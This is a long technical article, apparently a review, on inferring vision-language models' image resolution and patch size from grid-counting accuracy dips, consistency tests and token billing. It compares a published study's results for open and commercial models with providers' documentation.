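If neither candidate were better, each win would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √(Yₐ + Y_b). Dividing the difference by this standard deviation gives z. With 180 wins for a and 120 for b, z is 60/17.3, or about 3.5. Hu and colleagues require a z of about 3.1, which would be exceeded by chance one time in 1,000. They accept a candidate only if it beats every other candidate by this margin. Random changes in the model's answers make the test less sensitive but don't favour either candidate.

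A high z shows that one candidate agrees with the original more often than another, but the cause could be unrelated to the provider's target resolution. Suppose the original grid is 1,024 pixels wide and its cells have an even number of pixels on each side. Resizing it to 512 pixels with simple averaging halves every cell exactly and keeps the edges sharp, while resizing it to 480 blurs many of them. The 512-pixel copy could then agree more often because it is more faithful to the original, even if the provider uses another size. Repeating the test with originals of several sizes would help to rule this out. A wrong candidate could also beat the others if the true S is missing from the list.

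The investigator doesn't know the provider's interpolation method either. If one uses bicubic and the other bilinear, even the copy at the true size will contain slightly different pixels. The same method can also give different results in different software. In an extreme example from *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, nearest-neighbour resizing turns a specially made 6 × 6 image completely black in Pillow and completely white in OpenCV. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) notes that Pillow's standard function smooths images when shrinking them to prevent false patterns, whichever filter the user chooses. A mismatch in method or software would usually weaken the result for the right candidate. The investigator can repeat the test with several methods and libraries, but each one adds more comparisons.

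Matching answers are also indirect evidence, because a model can give the same answer to two different inputs. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) describe a method that might provide a sharper test. They construct pairs of images that have different correct answers but become bit-for-bit identical after one particular resizing step. This is possible because many resizing programs use whole-number weights, so certain differences between images cancel exactly. In all 18 pairs they scored, the model gave the same output for both images.

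An investigator could build such a pair for each candidate S. If the guess were right, the model couldn't distinguish the two images, and if it were wrong, the model's answers would probably differ. This would test S itself rather than the ratio S/P. The investigator would also have to guess the interpolation method correctly. Cakiroglu and colleagues designed the pairs to evaluate systems that check a model's reasoning and didn't use them to recover settings. The construction was impossible for 3 of the 20 configurations they examined.

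### Does alignment erase the edges?

Hu and colleagues say that alignment "erases" the boundaries between cells. This is true within each patch, but the image as a whole still contains all the information needed to count the cells.

A standard vision encoder first multiplies the pixel values in each patch by sets of learned weights and adds up the results for each set. The sets that detect edges are positive on one side of the patch and negative on the other, so they cancel out and give zero when the patch is a single colour, as every patch is in an aligned grid. Other sets don't cancel out this way, and their output depends on the patch's colour, so a red patch and a green patch still get different numerical descriptions.

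The grid remains visible in these differences. With 48-pixel cells and 16-pixel patches, a row of six cells becomes 18 patches in six groups of three. A model could count the cells by comparing neighbouring patches to find where the colour changes. Later layers of the encoder can make such comparisons because they combine information from different patches.

Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that encoders retain this information. They trained a small network, called a probe, to read the colour of every cell from a vision encoder's output. One test used 32 × 32 grids in 512-pixel images, so each cell was 16 pixels wide. This grid aligns exactly with the 16-pixel patches of Qwen3-VL-8B. It also aligns with the patches of InternVL3.5-8B, which resizes the image to 448 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches, so each patch spans T(512) = 14 × 512/448 = 16 pixels of the original image. The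 probes read 100% of the cells correctly for both models.

Alignment even made the colours easier to read. The probes were generally more accurate at aligned grid sizes than at neighbouring ones, where patch boundaries split the cells. The researchers gave the probes the number of cells in advance, so their accuracy doesn't show that the encoder had counted them, but a complete map of the colours is enough to work out the count.

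The valleys must therefore depend partly on how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output. Other studies have found similar gaps between what a model encodes and what it answers:

- El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, found that probes could often recover the correct number of objects from the internal activations of four open models, even when the models answered wrongly. Having a model try again when a probe predicted an error raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points.
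- In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), a probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy using the encoder's output, while the complete model managed 49.71%.

The two studies make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it, because neither varied the alignment of a grid. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a way to test it on open models. It measures errors in the visual part of the model by comparing the true count with the count a probe recovers, and errors in the language part by comparing the recovered count with the model's answer. Measuring both kinds of error at aligned and unaligned cell sizes would show which part of the model produces the valleys.

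Merging patches into image tokens could also cause the valleys. If it did, they would be 2P apart in a model that merges 2 × 2 blocks. Hu and colleagues found a period of 16 for Qwen3-VL, which merges 16-pixel patches in this way, so the patches are the likelier cause. An investigator who finds a period of 32 in a closed model can't tell whether the model uses 32-pixel patches or merges 2 × 2 blocks of 16-pixel patches.

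If the valleys come from how a model uses its tokens, better training could remove them without any change to S or P. Zhang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-VL's encoder as part of the full model raised the share of cells a probe could read in a 32 × 32 grid from 75.39% to 100%. They suggest that training on charts, tables and documents may be one reason. Clear valleys are therefore much more informative than their absence, which could simply mean that the model has learned to count aligned grids.

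### When the settings cannot be recovered

The formulas assume that the pipeline doesn't crop the image, that it treats a square image as a square, and that it uses one stable target resolution. They also assume that patches don't overlap, because if they did, every cell edge would fall inside at least one patch.

Cropping can change the inferred ratio or hide the valleys. Suppose a pipeline resizes every image to 576 pixels, keeps the central 512 and cuts them into 16-pixel patches. The encoder receives 32 patches per side, but the period depends on the size before cropping, so the investigator would infer a ratio of 576/16 = 36. If the pipeline resized to 592 pixels, it would trim 40 pixels, or two and a half patches, from each side. Cells of the right width would then have their edges in the middle of patches, and no cell size would produce full alignment. Markers near the borders can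 reveal a fixed crop, but some pipelines may choose the crop according to the content. A pipeline that trimmed blank borders would remove the black padding, and with it the effect of the second stage.

A pipeline that changed the shape of a square image would have different horizontal and vertical periods. If it resized a 448-pixel canvas to 512 pixels wide and 448 high, with 16-pixel patches, the period on the original canvas would be 14 pixels horizontally and 16 vertically. The smallest square cell aligned in both directions would be 112 pixels wide, so a 6 × 6 grid of these cells wouldn't fit on the canvas.

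Tiling can give the model the same image at two scales. *CARES* (2025) describes a version for LLaVA-NeXT that splits a square image into up to 2 × 2 tiles and adds a view of the whole. The overall view and each tile produce 576 tokens apiece, or 24 × 24 patches if there is one token per patch. On a 672-pixel canvas, the period would be 28 pixels in the overall view and 14 in the tiles, so the investigator might infer a ratio of 24 or 48, depending on which view the model used. The model could also avoid some errors by using whichever view was unaligned, which would leave faint valleys or none.

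Random resizing would blur the valleys. If the provider randomly chose a target resolution between 480 and 544 pixels for each request and kept 16-pixel patches, the second valley on a 512-pixel canvas could fall anywhere between about 30 and 34 pixels, and the fifth between about 75 and 85. Averaging over many requests would largely flatten the later valleys, which are the most useful for estimating the ratio.

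Hu and colleagues accept that their method can fail under such conditions. If the period doesn't change with the canvas as predicted, or no candidate does clearly best on the consistency test, they recommend reporting the settings as non-identifiable rather than forcing an estimate.

A model that can run image tools may open the uploaded file in a program and count the colour changes directly. Its answers would then not depend on the encoder. Accuracy would be high at every cell size, with or without padding, and the investigator couldn't infer S or P from the answers. To use the probe on such a system, the investigator would have to turn the tools off or confirm that the model hadn't used them.

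## Grid-counting results on open and commercial models

Hu and colleagues ran the grid-counting probe on three open models with public settings (Qwen3-VL 30B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and InternVL 3.5 30B) and four commercial models (Claude 3.7, Claude 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o). The open models serve as controls because anyone can compare their inferred settings with the real ones.

Most of the tests used a 6 × 6 grid in eight colours. For each cell size, the researchers ran six rounds of 200 images, making 1,200 queries. The prompt told the model that the grid was square and asked for its size, so the model only had to give one number.

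Eight colours probably make the grid easier to read than two or three. When Zhang and colleagues tested grid copying, Qwen3-VL-8B got 69.59% of the cells in a 6 × 6 grid right with three colours and 81.76% with eight. They suggest that a model has more trouble tracking its position among cells that look alike.

One of the eight colours is black, the same colour as the canvas in the padded tests, so a black cell on the outer edge of the grid merges with the canvas. But a whole outer column disappears in only about one in 262,000 images. The colour patterns are also the same at every cell size, so this merging can't produce valleys at regular intervals.

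### Open models with known settings

Qwen3-VL 30B had clear valleys at cell sizes of 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which implies a patch size of 16 pixels, the correct value for the Qwen3-VL family. Guessing the patch size from the encoder's origins might have given the wrong answer because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the 8B and 32B versions use an encoder whose design was originally optimised for 14-pixel patches.

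Qwen2.5-VL 72B counted less accurately overall, and its curve was noisier, with wider valleys at around 42, 56, 70, 84 and 98 pixels. Hu and colleagues infer a patch size of 14 and count this as a successful recovery. Anyone can check the patch size against the model's public configuration. Wide valleys would be harder to interpret in a closed model. For example, a valley from 41 to 46 pixels would fit either three 14-pixel patches or three 15-pixel ones.

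InternVL 3.5 30B, which resizes images to 448 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches, was the control for fixed-resolution pipelines. As the theory predicts, the plain grids produced no regular valleys. Regular valleys appeared when the grids were padded, with a period of 14 on a 448-pixel canvas and 16 on a 512-pixel one. Both give a ratio S/P of 32. In the consistency test, 448 did better than the other candidates, including 512. Dividing 448 by 32 gives the correct patch size of 14.

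This control is especially useful because GPT-4o turned out to have the same ratio, so only the consistency test can tell the two models apart. If 512-pixel copies won that test only because they were sharper, they should have won for InternVL as well. However, Hu and colleagues say only that 448 had a "significantly higher winning rate" and don't publish the counts.

The method gave the right settings for all three controls, but three successes can't establish a low error rate. A method that failed half the time would still get all three right one time in eight. The researchers also read the open models' curves by eye, when the correct answers were already public. They published statistical tests for Claude 3.7 and the two GPT models but not for any of the controls, so nobody knows how often the test picks the wrong period.

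### Claude and GPT-4.1-mini

Claude 3.7 had valleys at 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, all multiples of 14. Hu and colleagues tested 20 periods, from 8 to 27 pixels, and a period of 14 pixels scored best. A period of 21 was also significant, which they attribute to 21 being 1.5 times 14. Claude 4.5 had valleys at the same five sizes, even though it reasons better than Claude 3.7. Hu and colleagues infer that both models use a dynamic-resolution pipeline with 14-pixel patches.

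GPT-4.1-mini had valleys at 32, 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which implies a dynamic-resolution pipeline and a patch size of 16. The only other period with a p-value of 0.01 or less was 8. Every multiple of 16 is also a multiple of 8, so a weaker result for 8 is expected if the true period is 16. The researchers repeated the sweep with 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids and report that the result held.

Changing the grid size is a useful check because some models are biased towards particular numbers. Le, Irawan and Vo (2026), in *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, asked ten open models to count simple shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was never right when there were 11 shapes, but was right 20.1% of the time when there were 12. LLaVA-1.5-7B was never right when there were 7, 8, 9 or 11.

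A model's preference for a particular number could hide valleys or exaggerate them. A model that tends to answer "6" when it can't make out the cells will get a 6 × 6 grid right even when the cells line up with the patches, while a tendency to answer "8" will make the valleys deeper. Hu and colleagues varied the grid size only for GPT-4.1-mini, so they didn't rule this out for the other models. The problem is bigger for curves without valleys, because a preference could have hidden the valleys but wouldn't by itself produce dips at regular intervals.

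The patch sizes for Claude and GPT-4.1-mini also depend on the assumption that their pipelines did not resize the test images. The grids at Claude's valleys were between 168 and 504 pixels wide. If the pipeline doubled the width and height of such small images and cut them into 28-pixel patches, the period would still be 14. This would be an unusual design, but a sweep of plain grids can't exclude it. The providers' published resizing rules are a better guide to whether it happens.

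### GPT-4o

When Hu and colleagues sent GPT-4o plain grids, its accuracy curve had no regular valleys. On a 448-pixel canvas, however, valleys appeared at 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels, a period of 14, which gives a ratio S/P of 32. The measured periods on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels were 15, 16 and 17, which match that ratio.

The table gives the published test results for the two GPT models. Lower values of both the statistic and the p-value are stronger evidence for a period.

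| Model and canvas | Inferred period | Statistic | p-value | Strongest rival | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no padding | 16 | −4.97 | 0.0001 | 8 | −1.57 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, 448 | 14 | −2.53 | 0.0001 | 21 | −4.82 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o, 480 | 15 | −1.66 | 0.0001 | 10 | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, 512 | 16 | −2.37 | 0.0001 | 8 | −1.40 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, 544 | 17 | −1.57 | 0.01 | 19 | −0.35 | 0.30 |

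The researchers use their own variant of Welch's formula, so the p-values are a better guide than t-statistics such as −1.57, which would ordinarily be unremarkable.

The result for the 448-pixel canvas is harder to interpret because periods of 14 and 21 have the same p-value, and 21 has the stronger statistic. The tie means little, since 0.0001 appears five times in the table and is probably the test's lower limit.

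The statistic for 21 may be stronger because of the small sample, since only three multiples of 21 fit on this canvas. One of them, 42, is a valley, and another, 63, is partly aligned if the true period is 14.

The rest of the data fits a period of 14 better than 21. A period of 21 would not explain the valleys at 28, 56 and 70 pixels. It would also imply a period of 24 on the 512-pixel canvas, where 24 is not significant (p = 0.29).

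The agreement across canvases is the best evidence for the ratio of 32. If there were no real periods and each of the 20 candidates were equally likely to rank first, the chance of matching the predictions on all three other canvases would be one in 8,000. The p-value of 0.01 on the 544-pixel canvas is also more convincing because the 448-pixel result had already predicted 17.

The curves also contain isolated dips that don't fit a regular pattern. Hu and colleagues treat these as outliers caused by randomness or quirks of the model. They may well be right, but they give no rule for telling an outlier from a valley. Someone reading the curve of an unfamiliar model could discard a real valley or keep a false one. The permutation test depends less on this judgement because, as they define it, it uses the accuracy at every cell size.

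### Choosing 512 pixels for GPT-4o

Hu and colleagues used the consistency test to compare four candidate target resolutions that fit a ratio of 32. In the table, a candidate wins when only its copy got the same answer as the original image.

| Candidates | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 and 448 | 320 | 109 | 771 | 10.2 |
| 512 and 480 | 383 | 118 | 700 | 11.8 |
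| 512 and 544 | 413 | 125 | 662 | 12.4 |
| 480 and 544 | 202 | 178 | 820 | 1.2 |
| 480 and 448 | 207 | 183 | 810 | 1.2 |
| 544 and 448 | 193 | 172 | 835 | 1.1 |

The 512-pixel copies won about three quarters of the comparisons that weren't ties, with z-values far above the threshold of 3.1. No other candidate clearly beat another. The researchers therefore infer S = 512 and P = 512/32 = 16.

The published figures contain two small errors, neither of which affects the conclusion. The paper gives z as 13.3 for 512 against 544, but the value calculated from the counts is 12.4, as shown in the table above. The counts for 512 against 480 add up to 1,201 instead of 1,200.

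The z-values may also be too high because the formula treats all 1,200 comparisons as independent, which they wouldn't be if the six repetitions used the same 200 images. In the worst case, where the repetitions added no information, the three large z-values would shrink to between 4.2 and 5.1, still above the threshold.

A more serious limitation is that the list of candidates leaves out 256 and 1,024 pixels, which also fit a ratio of 32. If the pipeline really resized images to 1,024 pixels, the 512-pixel copy might still beat the other three, because doubling an image blurs it less than enlarging it by an awkward factor. The test therefore shows only that 512 is the best of four likely candidates. Adding 256 and 1,024 would have strengthened the result with little extra work.

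The inferred target of 512 pixels also applies only to GPT-4o's handling of low-detail requests. To save tokens, the researchers normally set OpenAI's `detail` parameter to "low". They also plotted GPT-4o's accuracy on padded canvases at "high", which adds crops of the image, and "auto", which chooses between "low" and "high", but they published no period tests or consistency counts for these settings.

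### What the measurements cost

One sweep covers about 40 cell sizes with 1,200 images each, or about 48,000 queries. Hu and colleagues estimate that a sweep uses around 10 million input and output tokens, or roughly 200 per query, on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. A reasoning model would probably use more tokens because its answers are longer.

They chose 1,200 images to get precise estimates, but they say the valleys are already visible with about 200. Using 200 images reduces a sweep to about 8,000 queries, which they price at 10 to 50 US dollars, depending on the provider and the length of the answers.

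A single sweep is enough only for a dynamic-resolution pipeline. For GPT-4o, the researchers ran one sweep without padding and four with it. Five sweeps come to 240,000 queries at full size, or 40,000 in the reduced version, which would cost 50 to 250 dollars at the same prices. Using two padded canvases instead of four would save money but give fewer chances to check whether the period moves as predicted.

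The consistency test adds at least 6,000 queries, for 1,200 original images and four resized copies of each. The published counts suggest that Hu and colleagues used more. The 512-pixel copies beat the 448-pixel ones by 211 and the 480-pixel ones by 265. If every comparison had used the same set of answers, the 448-pixel copies would have beaten the 480-pixel ones by 54, but they lost by 24. The researchers most likely collected new answers for each pair, which would take 21,600 queries in total.

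These query counts are high compared with earlier work on image classifiers. Sitawarin and colleagues needed an average of 632 queries to find a classifier's resizing settings without prior knowledge, about a thirteenth as many as in the reduced sweep.

Prior knowledge could reduce the number of queries here too. An investigator who only wanted to know whether a model used 14- or 16-pixel patches could compare four multiples of 14 (42, 56, 70 and 84) with four multiples of 16 (48, 64, 80 and 96). With 200 images per size, this would take 1,600 queries, but it could miss a patch size the investigator hadn't thought of.

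### When alignment makes cells easier to read

The probes that Zhang and colleagues trained for their Grid2Matrix benchmark usually read cells more accurately when the grid lined up with the patches, which seems to contradict these results.

The researchers kept every image at 512 × 512 pixels and varied the number of cells from 20 × 20 to 64 × 64.

Accuracy generally fell as the cells got smaller, but it peaked at 32 × 32, where each patch holds exactly one cell, and again at 48 × 48, where three cells span every two patches. A cell's position within its patch explains much of this pattern. The probes did best on cells that lay inside a patch without touching its edge, less well on cells that touched the edge, and worst on cells split between patches. When several cells shared a patch, the one that covered most of it was the easiest to read.

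The 64 × 64 grid is an exception that fits the same explanation. Each patch contains exactly four cells, so no cell is split, but every cell touches a patch edge. The probes did slightly better on some misaligned grids of similar size, such as 62 × 62 and 65 × 65, because some of their cells lie inside a patch without touching its edge.

The different tasks could explain much of the apparent conflict. A model can read a cell's colour more easily from a patch that contains only that colour. But to count cells, it has to find the boundaries between them, and a patch that contains two colours marks a boundary. Alignment removes these mixed patches, which would help with reading colours but could make counting harder.

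Cell size probably matters as well, because misalignment obscures the colour of a small cell much more than that of a large one. The cells in the probe tests were between half a patch and 1.6 patches wide, while Hu and colleagues found valleys at cell sizes of two patches or more. A 50-pixel cell always contains at least four complete 16-pixel patches, so its colour is easy to read wherever the patch edges fall. An 11-pixel cell never fills a patch, and if it is split, its colour is mixed with its neighbours' in every patch it touches.

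*Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to count disks 14 pixels wide, placed at varying positions relative to 16-pixel patches. When each disk sits in its own patch, a model can find the total by counting the occupied patches, but this shortcut no longer works when disks straddle the boundaries. The placement of the disks changed how quickly the model learned to count.

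This suggests that splitting objects can also make counting harder, at least when they are small. It doesn't contradict the explanation for the valleys, because a disk inside a patch still has a visible outline, while an aligned grid cell fills its patches completely and leaves no edge inside them.

Grid cells also touch one another, and Le and colleagues found that models have particular trouble counting objects that touch. Accuracy fell sharply in all ten models when shapes touched or nearly touched, and InternVL3-8B scored only 8.9% on one such layout. Larger shapes were easier to count, with the models averaging 52.98% on a layout with larger circles and 39.08% on small shapes centred in a patch.

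The probes also read the encoder's output directly, whereas the valleys come from complete models, which can lose information after the encoder. Le and colleagues trained small detectors to locate objects from the signals at several points inside open models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector for Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.554 at the component that passes visual information to the language model, but only 0.282 inside the language model.

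*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar gap in tests with computer-generated Go boards. Simple probes could still read quantities from the visual part of a model at counts where the complete model failed.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of complete models, InternVL3.5-8B copied every 4 × 4 grid without a mistake. Each cell in these images is exactly eight patches wide, so the grid is fully aligned. The prompt stated the number of rows and columns, so the model didn't have to count them. The result fits the idea that alignment interferes with counting more than with reading colours, although a grid of 16 large cells may be too easy to reveal a problem.

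The published figures for Qwen3-VL-8B on the same grid are unusable because they contradict each other. The table lists 0% of grids copied perfectly and 96.6% of cells copied correctly. But if every 16-cell grid has at least one mistake, cell accuracy can't exceed 93.75%.

The findings are therefore compatible, but nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly. A researcher could give one open model two tasks on the same set of aligned and unaligned grids. In the first, the model would count the cells. In the second, it would be told the grid's size and asked to copy the colours. If the explanation is right, alignment should make the counting worse but not the copying.

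### Replication and newer models

As of October 2026, the grid-counting attack appears to have no public code, no independent replication, and no published test on models released since the middle of the year. The paper was accepted at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but peer reviewers don't normally repeat experiments. The paper's adversarial images offer some indirect support for the commercial settings, but this evidence is not independent.

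Researchers could replicate the results without the original code, because Hu and colleagues published their prompt and a short outline of the program that draws the grids. Qwen3-VL 30B would be a good starting point, since its settings are public and its downloaded weights don't change. The commercial results are more urgent to check, because a provider can update or withdraw a model at any time, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

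The four commercial models are also a narrow sample, since all come from Anthropic or OpenAI and only GPT-4o appeared to use a fixed-resolution pipeline. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work on Google's models or on pipelines that combine tiles with an overall view.

Zhang and colleagues tested some newer models. GPT-5.2 copied 94.3% of 12 × 12 grids without a mistake, and Gemini 3 Pro copied all of them. Both copied every 6 × 6 grid correctly. However, the image size was fixed and the prompt gave the grid's dimensions, so the tests did not measure how well the models count cells and could not reveal valleys in accuracy as cell size changes.

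If these models still miscount aligned grids, their high accuracy elsewhere should make the valleys easier to see. If they count aligned grids correctly, the curve will be flat and the probe won't reveal the patch size. An investigator could make the task harder with larger grids, but a 12 × 12 grid is twice as wide as a 6 × 6 grid with cells of the same size, which would halve the number of valleys that fit on a padded canvas.

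## What documentation and token counts already disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough about their pipelines to check most of the values inferred for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude. Hu and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the kind of settings they recover as "not disclosed in APIs or model documentation". Token counts and pixel coordinates can reveal more, often with far fewer queries than a grid-counting sweep.

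### The published rules

OpenAI prepares images in two ways. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models, it cuts them into tiles. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Images and vision*, a developer guide, gives these steps for high detail:

1. Scale the image to fit in a 2,048-pixel square.
2. Scale it so that its shortest side is 768 pixels long.
3. Count the 512-pixel squares in the image.
4. Charge 170 tokens for each square (on GPT-4o), plus 85 base tokens.

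OpenAI scales a 1,024 × 1,024 image down to 768 × 768 pixels, divides it into four tiles and charges for 4 × 170 + 85 = 765 tokens. At low detail, the model receives a 512 × 512 version of the image, and OpenAI charges for only the 85 base tokens, whatever the size of the upload.

For most of its newer models, OpenAI counts 32-pixel patches instead and limits the number per image. In the current guide, the limit for GPT-6 Astra at high detail is 2,500 patches. A 2,048-pixel square would need 4,096, so OpenAI shrinks it to 1,600 pixels on each side, which needs exactly 2,500. It then multiplies the patch count by 1.2 and charges 3,000 tokens. The setting names can be misleading, because GPT-5.4 has looser limits at low detail than at high detail. OpenAI would charge 4,916 tokens for the same image at low detail and 3,000 at high.

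OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* does this arithmetic for developers. It shows the resized dimensions, the number of patches and the multiplier for a chosen model and image size.

Claude's patches are 28 pixels wide, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, and each uses one token. On the standard tier, an image can have at most 1,568 pixels per side and 1,568 tokens in total. Claude 4.7 and later models have higher limits of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. An image within both limits isn't resized. Claude then pads the right and bottom edges to the next multiple of 28 pixels. Anthropic also publishes a short program that calculates the exact resized dimensions.

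Google discloses less. It publishes token limits for Gemini 3 and 4, which go up to 2,240 tokens per image, but not the pixel dimensions or patch size.

### How the inferred values compare

| Model | Inferred with the probe | Published by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, low detail | Resizes every image to 512 pixels; 16-pixel patches | 512 × 512 version; no patch size |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No single target size; 16-pixel patches | No resizing within the limits; 32-pixel patches |
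| Claude 4.5 | No single target size; 14-pixel patches | No resizing within the limits; 28-pixel patches |

For GPT-4o at low detail, the inferred target of 512 pixels matches OpenAI's guide. This is good evidence that the method works on a commercial model, though the setting was already public. The test wasn't blind, since the researchers cited OpenAI's documentation on the `detail` parameter and included 512 among their four candidates.

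The guide doesn't explain what happens to images smaller than 512 pixels, but the probe provides some evidence. If OpenAI only shrank images, a 448-pixel canvas would have stayed at 448, and 16-pixel patches would have given a period of 16. The measured period was 14, so GPT-4o's pipeline apparently enlarges small images too. The guide also gives no patch size for GPT-4o, so the inferred value of 16 comes only from the probe.

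Under Claude's published rule, the pipeline could not have doubled small images and cut them into 28-pixel patches, because the test grids were well within the limits and would have kept their size.

Anthropic has become more open about these details. In October 2025, it published only an approximate formula for token counts, width × height / 750, and a table of the largest images it would not resize. Even these were a strong hint that each token covers a 28-pixel square, since an area of 750 pixels is a square about 27.4 pixels wide, and six of the nine different side lengths in the table are multiples of 28.

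### Why the patch sizes differ by a factor of two

The published patch sizes for Claude and GPT-4.1-mini are twice the inferred ones. Both models probably merge each 2 × 2 block of patches into one image token, and the providers probably count the merged blocks. Merging would turn 14-pixel patches into 28-pixel blocks and 16-pixel patches into 32-pixel blocks. Neither provider says that its models merge patches, but this explanation would fit the result for Qwen3-VL, whose valleys followed its patches and not its merged blocks.

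The published sizes may also be the true patch sizes. With 32-pixel patches, a grid of 48-pixel cells would have two of its five interior lines in each direction on patch edges, which might be enough to lower accuracy. The dips in accuracy would then be spaced at half the patch size. The published period tests don't rule this out. For Claude 3.7, Hu and colleagues tested periods only up to 27 pixels, one short of the documented 28, and the results they list for GPT-4.1-mini don't include 32.

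Moving the grid would help decide between the two explanations. An investigator could send GPT-4.1-mini a grid of 64-pixel cells with a 16-pixel black border on the left and top. If the relevant patches are 16 pixels wide, every line still falls on a patch edge and the valley should remain. If they are 32 pixels wide, every line falls in the middle of a patch and the valley should disappear.

The GPT-4.1-mini results also show how a probe can expose a gap in the documentation. The June guide described low detail as a 512 × 512 version of the image and didn't exempt any model. The regular valleys in the plain sweep show that GPT-4.1-mini didn't resize every grid to 512 pixels. OpenAI's current guide lists the same size limits for the model at every detail level. However, the valleys would also fit a rule that only shrank images larger than 512 pixels, because the grids that produced them were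 at most 480 pixels wide. Another valley at 96-pixel cells, which make a 576-pixel grid, would rule out that rule.

### GPT-4o at high detail

At high detail, GPT-4o receives both tiles and an overview of the whole image. From OpenAI's rules, we can predict the period in each view, assuming 16-pixel patches and a 512-pixel overview.

The prediction depends on whether OpenAI enlarges small images. Taken literally, the June guide's second step would enlarge a 480-pixel canvas to 768 pixels, a factor of 1.6. Each patch in the tiles would then cover 10 pixels of the canvas, and each patch in the overview would cover 15. But according to the current guide, OpenAI scales the shortest side to 768 pixels only if it is longer than that. A 480-pixel canvas would then keep its size and fit in one tile, and each patch would cover 16 pixels.

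| Canvas (pixels) | Period in the overview | Period in the tiles, if enlarged | Cell sizes aligned in both views, if enlarged | Period in the tile, if not enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 14 | 9.3 | 28, 56 | 16 |
| 480 | 15 | 10 | 30, 60 | 16 |
| 512 | 16 | 10.7 | 32, 64 | 16 |

The deepest valleys should appear at cell sizes that align in both views, because the model then has no unaligned view to use. With enlargement, these would be 30 and 60 pixels on a 480-pixel canvas. Without enlargement, no cell size that fits on that canvas would align in both views, and the valleys might be faint.

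The 512-pixel canvas gives the clearest test. Without enlargement, the tile and the overview would be the same size, so the curve should have valleys at every multiple of 16, as it does at low detail. With enlargement, only the valleys at 32 and 64 should stand out.

Hu and colleagues publish curves for all three canvas sizes, but they don't report the accuracy values or run their period test on the curves. For one pair of curves, the main text gives a canvas of 448 pixels and the captions give 480, which changes where the valleys should appear. These curves therefore can't yet confirm either version of the rule.

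The token charge for a single query could show whether OpenAI enlarges a 480-pixel square. The charge would be 765 tokens if OpenAI enlarged the image, because it would then need four tiles, and 255 if it didn't. Oran Looney's blog post *A Picture is Worth 170 Tokens* (2024) gives a total of 255 tokens for a 512-pixel square. This fits the current wording and makes a period of 10 unlikely, if OpenAI's charges reflect how it processes the image.

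### Inferring the rules from a bill

An investigator without documentation could still learn a lot by changing an image's size and watching the token count. On Claude's standard tier, a square image uses 1,296 tokens at every width from 981 to 1,008 pixels. At 1,009 pixels it needs a 37th row and column of patches, and the count jumps to 1,369. The next jump comes 28 pixels later. Finding two neighbouring jumps by binary search would take fewer than 20 requests, while even the smaller version of a grid-counting sweep would take about 8,000.

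For squares larger than 1,092 pixels on a side, the count stays at 1,521, which shows that Claude is shrinking the image. The token count for a single document can also reveal resizing. In one of Anthropic's examples, a scanned page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels would use 2,145 tokens at full size, but Claude shrinks it to 924 × 1,307 pixels, for which the formula gives 1,551 tokens.

The shape of the test image also affects what token counts reveal. Under the tile rule, GPT-4o's count for a square changes only once, when the image becomes wider than 512 pixels, so squares can't reveal the 768-pixel limit. The limit does change the count for an 800 × 1,600 image, which would need eight tiles at full size but only six after OpenAI shrinks it to 768 × 1,536. The count would be 1,105 tokens instead of 1,445.

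Token counts can also show whether a documented setting works. In August 2026, a commenter on OpenAI's developer forum wrote in *Patch and resizing behavior for Gpt 5.6* that low detail had never worked on GPT-5 models, despite the documentation. OpenAI's current guide states that GPT-5.6 fits low-detail images within 512 × 512 pixels. A 1,024-pixel square image at low detail would use 308 tokens if the setting works as documented and 1,229 if it has no effect. In *GPT 5 Nano ignores the detail parameter on image inputs*, another user cited similar evidence from a low-detail image that used 1,254 tokens.

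This method fails when the token count is fixed. GPT-4o charges 85 tokens for every low-detail image, so the target resolution can't be inferred from the count. The grid-counting probe could recover the resolution because it relies on the model's answers instead.

### Where token counts mislead

The positions of the jumps in token count are more informative than the counts themselves, because providers can multiply a count for commercial reasons. OpenAI charges 170 tokens per tile on GPT-4o but 5,667 on GPT-4o-mini. If each token were a real patch, GPT-4o-mini would be cutting each 512-pixel tile into patches less than 7 pixels wide. A pricing decision is much more plausible. OpenAI also lowered the multiplier for GPT-5.4-nano from 2.46 in June to 1.2 in the current guide, which by itself is no reason to think that the encoder changed.

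A documented limit can also have no effect on the bill. GPT-4.1-mini has a maximum side of 2,048 pixels and a budget of 6,144 patches. An image within the pixel limit can't have more than 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, so the patch budget never applies. The June guide gave a budget of 1,536 patches for the same model, which would have affected many images. A 2,048-pixel square would use about 2,464 tokens under the June rule and 6,636 under the current one, so a single request would be enough to tell which rule is in force.

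Billing errors are harder to deal with. The Gemini 2.0 user who reported a fourfold overcharge in *Incorrect Image Token Calculation Results in Overcharging* also listed two larger ones:

| Image (pixels) | Tokens charged | Multiple of Google's 258-token unit |
|---|---|---|
| 384 × 128 | 1,032 | 4 |
| 384 × 64 | 1,806 | 7 |
| 1 × 128 | 3,354 | 13 |

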